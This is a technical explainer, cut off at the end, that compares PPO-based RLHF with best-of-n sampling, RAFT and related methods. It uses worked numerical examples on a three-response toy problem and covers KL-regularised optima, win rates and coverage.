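# Reward-ranked fine-tuning, reinforced self-training and relative-reward regression (RAFT, ReST, REBEL) compared with RLHF

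## The RLHF objective and the policy-gradient methods used to optimise it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or helpfulness, because people who cannot specify a good answer can often still pick the better of two. RLHF became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that it is now one component of post-training, the steps that turn a pretrained text predictor into a usable assistant.

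Basic RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. They have usually done this with a policy-gradient algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs a lot of memory and careful tuning.

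RAFT, ReST and REBEL, published in 2023 and 2024, keep the reward model but replace PPO with methods closer to supervised learning. RAFT fine-tunes on the highest-scored samples, ReST repeats rounds of sampling and filtering, and REBEL fits the model's probabilities to differences in reward. Comparing them with PPO requires first defining the problem PPO solves, which can be stated and solved exactly.

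### Policy, reference model and reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). This distribution is the model's policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

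In a small example that can be worked by hand, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the highest-scoring response is also the least likely. Before any training, the mean reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6.

The scores themselves come from comparisons, by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of pairwise contests. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

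$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With the rewards above, a labeller should prefer B to A about 73% of the time and C to A about 88%. To train the reward model, developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. This fits the formula to the pairs by maximum likelihood. People's choices may not follow the formula, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

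The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to all three rewards in the example would not change any predicted preference. Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can be different for every prompt. If $r(x,y)$ fits the comparisons, so does $r(x,y) + f(x)$ for any function $f$ of the prompt alone. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two such reward functions as equivalent. Responses to different prompts can therefore have the same score but differ in quality, which matters for any method that compares scores across prompts. Some developers choose to shift the rewards so that they average zero, though the comparisons do not require it.

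### The objective and its optimum

If the mean reward were all that counted, the best policy would answer C every time. With a real reward model this goes wrong. The model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy that chases the score without restraint drifts away from such text; Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that its output loses coherence. So the standard objective charges the policy for moving:

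$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Training averages the objective over prompts, but the optimum for each prompt does not depend on the others, so the derivation uses a single prompt.

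Put both terms under one sum and drop the prompt from the notation. The objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let $Z$ be its sum over all responses and divide by it:

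$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is now $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The term with $Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and normalised. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies each weight and $Z$ by the same factor, which cancels, so equivalent reward functions have the same optimum as well as the same preferences.

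For the example with $\beta = 1$, the three weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, 2.326, gives about 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.612 | 1.56 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
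| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

At $\beta = 1$ the most likely response is still B, because C had such a low probability before training. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward but scores lower on the objective than the initial policy. If $\beta$ is halved, C becomes the most likely response.

Developers can't apply the formula for the optimal policy directly to a real language model, because $Z$ sums over every possible response and nobody can enumerate them. A real policy is also a network whose weights affect all prompts at once, so developers can't simply overwrite its probabilities as they could in a table of three numbers. In practice they have to work from samples.

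In training on mathematics or code, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks a response against a known answer or test. Lambert reports that many such training runs omit the KL penalty.

### Policy gradients and PPO

A policy-gradient method samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and changes the network's weights $\theta$ so that well-scored responses become more likely. It rests on a short identity. The gradient of the mean reward is $\sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

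$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it without differentiating the reward model. To include the KL penalty, one replaces $r(y)$ with the shaped reward $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm built on this identity.

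Policy-gradient estimates are noisy, and a constant offset in the rewards can make them noisier. If every reward is positive, the gradient pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones, and only averaging over many samples corrects this. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward can greatly reduce the variance. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[b\, \nabla \log \pi] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

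In the example, a baseline of 0.6 (the current mean) gives A an advantage of −0.6, B +0.4 and C +1.4. If the policy has one adjustable logit per response, the expected gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage: −0.30 for A, +0.16 for B and +0.14 for C. At the start of training, B's logit gains slightly more than C's, though C is the better response, because C is sampled only one time in ten. Training converges at $\pi^*$, where all three responses have the same shaped reward, 0.844, so every advantage is zero.

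PPO adds two things to this. One is a value network, a second trained model that predicts the eventual reward from each partial response and so supplies a baseline token by token. The other is a limit on the size of each update. PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch of samples, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that produced them. The algorithm corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ of the new probability to the old, and maximises

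$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, raising it further earns nothing. If each response in the example were a single token and $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, C could move from 0.1 to 0.12 in one round before the clip took effect, and would need at least seven such rounds to reach 0.318. The limit is a soft one. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, point out that clipping only sets the gradient to zero for some samples, and cannot guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old.

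This setup requires holding four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the value network and the reward model. Training updates both the policy and the value network, which is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) observes that it is difficult to train a value network that is accurate at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the complete response.

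Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's safeguards suit a different setting, in which a randomly initialised network learns from scratch and one bad update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their tests on Llama-7B models, reward was highest when the estimator ignored the value network's predictions of future reward, and it fell steadily as the estimator relied on them more. Turning off clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss per batch, did no meaningful harm. Across two preference datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries, the plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win-rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons won. These results on preference data may not carry over to long chains of reasoning, but they do mean that a method which beats PPO has not necessarily beaten policy gradients.

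### RLOO, GRPO and DPO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keep the policy gradient but drop the value network. Both sample several responses to the same prompt and use the group's rewards to compute a baseline, which also cancels any constant the reward model adds for that prompt. For example, if four samples have rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2, RLOO compares each with the average of the other three, so the advantages are −1, −1, +0.33 and +1.67. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, 0.75, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.83, giving about −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. The two sets differ only in scale. The original GRPO also keeps PPO's clipped ratio and puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas RLOO puts it in the reward. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, scores the samples with a reward model, although *Aligning Large Language Models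 with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model. A verifier can replace the reward model, as it can in PPO. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods without a value network are now the favoured line of work.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) goes further and does without both the sampling loop and the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the closed-form optimum and solve it for the reward:

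$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it vanishes from the difference between two responses. In the example, the log-ratio for C is log(0.318/0.1) ≈ 1.16 and for B it is log(0.467/0.4) ≈ 0.16; the difference is 1, exactly the gap between their rewards. For the policy in training, call this log-ratio $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, again without the prompt in the notation. Substituting differences in $s$, multiplied by $\beta$, into the Bradley-Terry formula turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy itself:

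$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big),$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Minimising it raises the first and lowers the second relative to each other, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. It is a classification problem on a fixed set of comparisons. REBEL uses the same cancellation of $Z$, but keeps the reward scores.

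### On-policy samples and coverage

Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from an earlier or different one. REINFORCE and RLOO are on-policy. PPO is nearly on-policy, but its samples are slightly stale by the last gradient step on a batch, which is why it uses the ratio $\rho$. DPO in its basic form is off-policy throughout, because labellers made their comparisons before training began. Other methods fall in between: they sample a large batch, train on it for a while and then sample again.

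Whatever the source of the samples, nobody can learn from them about a response that never appears. Coverage puts a number on this. It is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the probability under the target policy to the probability under the distribution that supplies the samples:

$$\max_y \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A small ratio means good coverage, and the minimum is 1. If the samples come from the reference model and the target is the optimum at $\beta = 1$, the largest ratio in the example is 0.318/0.1, or about 3.2, for C. For a target that always answers C, the largest ratio is 10. If the reference model gave C a probability of 0.001, that ratio would be 1,000, and C would appear on average once in a thousand samples. If the probability were zero, the ratio would be infinite and reweighting the samples would not help.

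On-policy sampling can improve coverage as training proceeds. Once the policy assigns C a probability of 0.318, the coverage ratio for the always-C target is about 3.1 with fresh samples, but still 10 with samples from the reference model. On-policy sampling can make coverage worse if the policy stops producing a response too early.

### Why "RL-free" is a loose label

Writers on these methods often divide them into reinforcement learning (RL) and "RL-free" alternatives. Ahmadian and colleagues apply the term "RL-free", in quotation marks, to DPO and RAFT because they skip the RL stage of the original pipeline. But Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, call ReST "an RLHF algorithm" and, more exactly, "a growing-batch RL algorithm", which gathers its data in large successive rounds. Gao and colleagues also call REBEL an RL algorithm,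 and its full name is REgression to RElative REward Based RL.

Gulcehre and colleagues show that when ReST fine-tunes on samples that pass a reward threshold, the part of its gradient that comes from those samples initially looks like a policy gradient with the filter's pass-or-fail result in place of the reward. In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 gives A, B and C weights of 0, 1 and 1, whereas the policy gradient with a baseline gives them −0.6, +0.4 and +1.4. *DeepSeekMath* generalises the point, describing supervised fine-tuning, filtered fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO as "either direct or simplified RL techniques". All of them move the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ times some coefficient, but they differ in where the samples come from, what supplies the reward and how the algorithm turns that reward into the coefficient.

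Jiang and colleagues instead reserve "RL" for online training on the model's own generations, which would exclude basic DPO and make ReST a borderline case. Under either definition, RAFT, ReST and REBEL drop the usual policy-gradient components, most importantly the value network and clipped updates. They still depend on the reward, so errors in the reward model still affect them.

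## Best-of-n sampling: choosing the highest-scored response

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A developer samples $n$ responses to a prompt from the reference model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The output is still random, so the procedure defines a policy, written $\pi^{(n)}$, which can be compared with the KL-regularised optimum $\pi^*$. RAFT learns to imitate $\pi^{(n)}$ in each round.

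### The distribution of the winner

Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a single sample from the reference model scores at most $r$. The winner scores at most $r$ only if all $n$ samples do. The samples are independent, so this happens with probability $F(r)^n$. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning a particular response $y$ is the difference between two such terms:

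$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(r(y))^n - F^-(r(y))^n,$$

where $F^-(r)$ is the probability of scoring strictly less than $r$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution in this form.

In the running example, $F$ is 0.5 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C. With $n = 4$, the fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.6561 and 1. The probabilities of A, B and C are the successive differences, about 0.06, 0.59 and 0.34. The mean reward rises from 0.6 to 1.28. The most likely answer is B rather than C, because all four draws miss C about 66% of the time.

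| n | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL | log n − (n−1)/n | Win rate | n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 1.84 | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 3.17 | 95.0% | 98.5% |

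Like $\beta$ in the RLHF objective, $n$ controls the trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model. A larger $n$ increases both.

### How far the policy drifts

Papers on best-of-n have commonly reported its KL divergence from the reference model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The formula is easy to derive if scores vary continuously, so that no response ever repeats. Describe each response by its quantile $u = F(r(y))$, the share of reference samples that score no higher. For one reference sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The uniform density is 1, so the KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over best-of-n winners:

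$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(n)}}\big[\log(n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(n)}}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner.

Language models produce discrete text, though, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is then only an upper bound. In the example, A covers every quantile from 0 to 0.5. Best-of-4 favours the upper end of that range over the lower end, but every quantile in it produces the same answer. Merging outcomes in this way cannot increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality), and for best-of-4 the true value is 0.53, while the formula gives 0.64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the data processing inequality to prove the bound under weaker assumptions, which allow different responses to share a score.

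The bound is looser when the same response is more likely to be sampled twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is negligible for long free-form answers and moderate $n$. But if the top-scored response has probability $p$ and $n$ is large compared with $1/p$, the true KL levels off at $\log(1/p)$ (log 10, or 2.30, in the example), while the formula grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues saw this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts that allow little variety in the response. For "What is the capital of France?", with the response's own log-likelihood as the reward, the formula was already loose at $n$ around 20. Published plots of reward against KL that rely on the formula therefore overstate the drift of best-of-n, which makes the method look worse than it is.

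### Win rate, and what follows from using only the ranking

The win rate of best-of-n against a single reference sample is at most $n/(n+1)$. If one of $n+1$ samples is assigned at random to the reference model, the highest-scored sample is among the other $n$ with probability $n/(n+1)$. Ties count as half a win, which lowers the win rate. In the example, a policy that always answers C ties with the reference model one time in ten, so the win rate cannot exceed 95%.

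The best-of-n policy and its win rate depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose the reward model gave C a score of 3 instead of 2. Best-of-4 would return the same answers with the same probabilities, whereas the KL-regularised optimum at $\beta = 1$ would raise C's probability from 0.32 to 0.56. Best-of-n therefore does not need a calibrated reward scale, but the drawback is that it treats narrow and large wins alike.

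The $n/(n+1)$ win rate is also no evidence of quality, because the same reward model selects the responses and scores the comparison. A reward model that only favored longer responses would also give best-of-4 a win rate close to 80%, as long as ties were rare. Only a separate judge, such as a human reader, can determine whether selection improved the responses.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

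Best-of-n and the RLHF optimum both reweight the reference model by an increasing function of the reward. The weight is $e^{r/\beta}$ for the RLHF optimum and, with continuous scores, proportional to $F(r)^{n-1}$ for best-of-n, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the reward under the reference model. Best-of-n is therefore the RLHF optimum for a different reward, $\log F(r)$, with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. How far it falls short of the optimum for the original reward depends on how the scores are distributed.

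In the example, best-of-4 loses little compared with the optimum at the same KL. That optimum has $\beta \approx 0.69$ and gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.13, 0.42 and 0.45. Its mean reward is 1.32, compared with 1.28 for best-of-4, so best-of-4 gets about 94% of the available gain, even though the two policies have different most common answers. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern in their own three-response example, where the policies could look very different while their curves of win rate against KL nearly coincided.

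Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when the two policies are identical for a response treated as a single unit. It happens only if

$$F(r) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r-b}{\beta(n-1)}\Big) \quad \text{for } r \le b,$$

which means that scores bunch up beneath a ceiling $b$ and thin out exponentially below it. No discrete distribution satisfies this exactly, and there is no particular reason to expect a learned reward model to come close.

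*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) considers responses of $m$ tokens, allows a KL divergence of $\delta$ per token, and sets $n = e^{m\delta}$. As $m$ grows, the mean reward per token of best-of-n approaches that of the optimal policy, and the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by $m$, goes to zero. The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar let each token depend on a fixed number of preceding ones and let the reward be a sum of local terms. A repetition penalty can be written this way, but a typical reward model scores the response as a whole.

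The required $n$ is a bigger obstacle to applying this result. Even at 0.1 nats of KL per token, a 100-token answer would need $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, samples. The theorem also concerns divergence per token, so the total may still grow with length. Mroueh gives a bound on the total for finite $n$, but it can be very weak. With the example's scores shifted to −1, 0 and 1, the bound for $n = 4$ is over 700, while the actual divergence is about 0.4. The numerical checks by Yang and colleagues are more encouraging. For randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum stayed below 0.01 for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5.

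Raising $n$ doesn't make plain best-of-n converge to $\pi^*$ for a fixed $\beta$, because it approaches always choosing the highest-scored response. A softened version picks one of the $n$ samples at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between this version and $\pi^*$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

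The case for plain best-of-n is stronger if the goal is win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL. This policy is the RLHF optimum with each score replaced by its quantile. If scores are continuous, best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point lower at the same KL, and the gap is widest at $n = 2$. The gap is also small in the example, even though it has only three responses. At a KL of 0.53, the best achievable win rate is 76.1%, compared with 75.8% for best-of-4 and 75.6% for the policy that maximises mean reward.

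All of this assumes that the reward model ranks responses correctly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) drops that assumption and measures the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ by how often it misorders two responses sampled from the reference model. The paper bounds how far the true win rate of best-of-n can fall short of any target policy's. One term of the bound is roughly $n\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, so too large an $n$ does harm when the reward model is imperfect. The other term shrinks as $n$ grows and depends on how well the reference model covers the target policy. When $n$ is tuned to balance the two terms, the worst-case guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method that only samples from the reference model and queries the reward model.

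Earlier work by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal for mean reward. This is compatible with the win-rate finding because the unfavourable cases for mean reward involve rare responses of very high value. Missing those responses lowers the average a good deal but hardly changes the win rate. Which result matters depends on whether the size of the reward is meaningful. When scores are learned from pairwise comparisons, win rate seems the safer target.

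These results also matter for comparisons with PPO. Yang and colleagues note that in experiments best-of-n often has a better trade-off between reward and KL than policies trained with reinforcement learning. No policy can beat the exact optimum, so where best-of-n did better, the trained policies must have fallen short of it. Best-of-n is therefore a hard baseline for any training method to beat, if we ignore the compute needed to run it.

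### Diminishing returns and the cost per answer

Each further sample helps less than the one before. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, bound the gain for rewards that lie between 0 and $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{i \le n} r(y_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}[r(y)] \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{B^2}{2} \log n}.$$

Doubling the right-hand side requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from 4 to 256. The bound is loose. In the example, with $B = 2$, the bound on the gain for best-of-4 is 1.67, while the actual gain is 0.68.

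Mroueh tightens the bound on the gain in mean reward to $\sqrt{2\sigma^2(\log n - (n-1)/n)}$ for rewards whose tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1, so the bound for best-of-4 falls to 1.13. More importantly, the gain of any policy, including one trained with PPO, can't exceed $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the policy's own divergence from the reference model. Only a reference model with a heavier upper tail of rewards, one that occasionally produces an exceptional response, would raise the bound.

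Measured gains can still be substantial at the values of $n$ people use. When Dong and colleagues sampled from a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model on a dialogue dataset, increasing $n$ from 8 to 32 raised the mean reward of the highest-scored response from 2.48 to 3.43. They got nearly the same improvement, to 3.41, by keeping $n$ at 8 and lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, from 1.0 to 0.7.

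Best-of-$n$ requires $n$ generations and $n$ reward-model scores for every answer a user receives. Generating the samples in parallel saves time but not computation. Another option is to keep sampling until a response reaches a fixed score. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat, and find that it raises reward with fewer samples than best-of-$n$ but has a worse trade-off between win rate and KL. With a threshold of 1 in the example, it needs two samples on average and reaches a mean reward of 1.2, close to the 1.28 of best-of-4, but its KL is 0.69 instead of 0.53. It also has no limit on how long a hard prompt might take.

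Best-of-n sampling must generate and score n responses for every answer, for as long as the model is in use. Training the model to give the selected response on its first attempt limits the repeated sampling to training, and each answer then requires only one generation.

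## RAFT: fine-tuning on the highest-scored responses

RAFT trains a language model to imitate best-of-$n$ by alternating between sampling from the model and fine-tuning it with ordinary supervised learning. Dong and colleagues introduced it as a lighter and more stable alternative to PPO.

### The three steps

Each round goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $n$ responses to each from the current model.
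2. Score the responses with the reward model and keep the highest-scored one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept responses, as if people had written them.

The next round samples from the updated model, and training stops when the reward levels off.

The kept responses are samples from the best-of-n policy $\pi^{(n)}$ of the current model. On average, then, the fine-tuning loss is

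$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(n)}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \text{constant},$$

which is smallest when $\pi_\theta = \pi^{(n)}$. In the running example with $n = 4$, about 6% of the winners are A, 59% are B and 34% are C, and with enough data the model would learn those probabilities. If the policy has one logit per response, the first gradient step moves each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the current one: −0.44 for A, +0.19 for B and +0.24 for C. The policy gradient gave −0.30, +0.16 and +0.14, so it raised B faster than C. RAFT raises C faster because four draws give a rare response more chances to appear, and C wins whenever it does.

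Dong and colleagues also describe a version that samples one response per prompt and keeps the top $1/n$ of the whole batch. It needs fewer generations, but scores for different prompts are not comparable, so the main version ranks responses within each prompt.

### The KL-penalised score

RAFT has no KL penalty by default. To add one, a developer can rank the responses by PPO's shaped reward, $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, instead of by the reward alone. Unlike in PPO, the penalty has no effect unless it changes which response ranks highest, because RAFT uses only the order of the scores.

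Suppose the model in the example has fitted one round at $n = 4$ exactly. The log-ratios for A, B and C are then −2.08, 0.39 and 1.24. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalised scores are 0.21, 0.96 and 1.88. The order is unchanged, so the penalty has no effect on the next round. With $\beta = 1$ the scores are 2.08, 0.61 and 0.76, so A now ranks first, and a second exact round would raise A's probability from 0.06 to 0.23 and put C's at 0.65. The optimum for $\beta = 1$ gives C a probability of only 0.32. At that optimum all three penalised scores are equal, so a small deviation can reorder them, and exact rounds will not necessarily settle there.

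In practice, fine-tuning takes smaller steps, and the penalty has a more gradual effect. When Dong and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 at $n = 8$, the model stayed closer to its starting point and its final reward fell from 2.143 to 2.029.

### Why one model at a time is enough

Sampling and fine-tuning require only the current model, and scoring requires only the reward model. A developer can save the text after each step, unload one model and load the next. The KL-penalised score also needs log-probabilities from the reference model, but these can be computed in a separate pass over the saved text. PPO typically holds all four of its models in memory at once.

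On Dong and colleagues' eight 48 GB GPUs, PPO ran out of memory with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, but they could have run RAFT with one of 13 billion.

Because sampling and training are separate, the responses can also come from a different model than the one being trained. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters reached a reward of 0.21 when trained on its own highest-scored responses, and 0.74 when trained on those of a LLaMA-7B model that was also being trained with RAFT. The separation also lets RAFT work on image generators. On one task with Stable Diffusion, RAFT took 8.4 minutes, while DDPO, a policy-gradient method, took 415 minutes to reach similar scores.

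### What ideal iteration would do

If every round fitted its target exactly, the rounds would compound quickly. If one sample from the starting model scores at most $r$ with probability $F(r)$, the winner of $n$ does so with probability $F(r)^n$. After one exact round the model itself has that distribution, so the winner of $n$ fresh samples has

$$\big(F(r)^n\big)^n = F(r)^{n^2}.$$

After $t$ rounds the exponent is $n^t$, so exact iteration is the same as best-of-$n^t$ from the starting model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) also point this out in *BOND*.

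| Exact rounds at n = 4 | Equivalent best-of-n | A | B | C | Responses generated per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 12 |

Two rounds bring C to about 0.81 with eight generations, while plain best-of-16 needs sixteen generations to reach the same value. A small $n$ doesn't limit how far the policy can drift, since four rounds at $n = 2$ produce the same policy as two at $n = 4$. When scores are continuous, the KL divergence after several rounds is close to $t \log n - 1$, so each round adds about $\log n$.

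*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that without an anchor, this process converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which in the example means always answering C. If each round mixes the new policy with the reference model in suitable proportions, the process converges to an equilibrium that trades win rate against KL divergence. Exact iteration therefore needs an anchor or a stopping rule, whatever the value of $n$.

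### Why real runs move much less

The runs by Dong and colleagues took 15 to 18 rounds to converge at $n = 8$. Fifteen exact rounds would equal best-of-n with about 35 trillion samples, at a KL divergence of up to 30. The trained model reached a reward of only 2.143, while best-of-8 from the starting model, which is equivalent to one exact round, got 2.48. At $n = 32$, the trained model reached 2.294 after ten or more rounds, compared with 3.43 for best-of-32.

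Part of the explanation is that the derivation assumes the same prompt is used in every round. In practice, each round used 2,048 prompts from a pool of 82,147, so even 18 rounds would use fewer than half the pool if no prompt repeated. Training also used only the highest-scored response to each prompt, a very rough approximation of $\pi^{(n)}$, and made two passes over each batch.

The other part is generalisation, because the test prompts were new to the model. A response may win through a habit that transfers to other prompts, such as giving more detail, or through a lucky phrase or fact that helps only on that prompt. A model can learn the habit in a few rounds, after which its $n$ samples differ mostly in luck and further rounds teach it little. The temperature experiments fit this account. The lower sampling temperature of 0.7 raised the starting model's best-of-8 reward by almost 1,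 but it raised the trained model's reward only from 2.143 to 2.198. At that temperature, the trained model's reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts.

So in practice, the model drifts only modestly under RAFT because it fits the selected responses imperfectly and because training stops when the reward levels off. A developer who trained for many rounds on a small, fixed set of prompts would be less protected against drift.

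### The 2023 comparison with PPO

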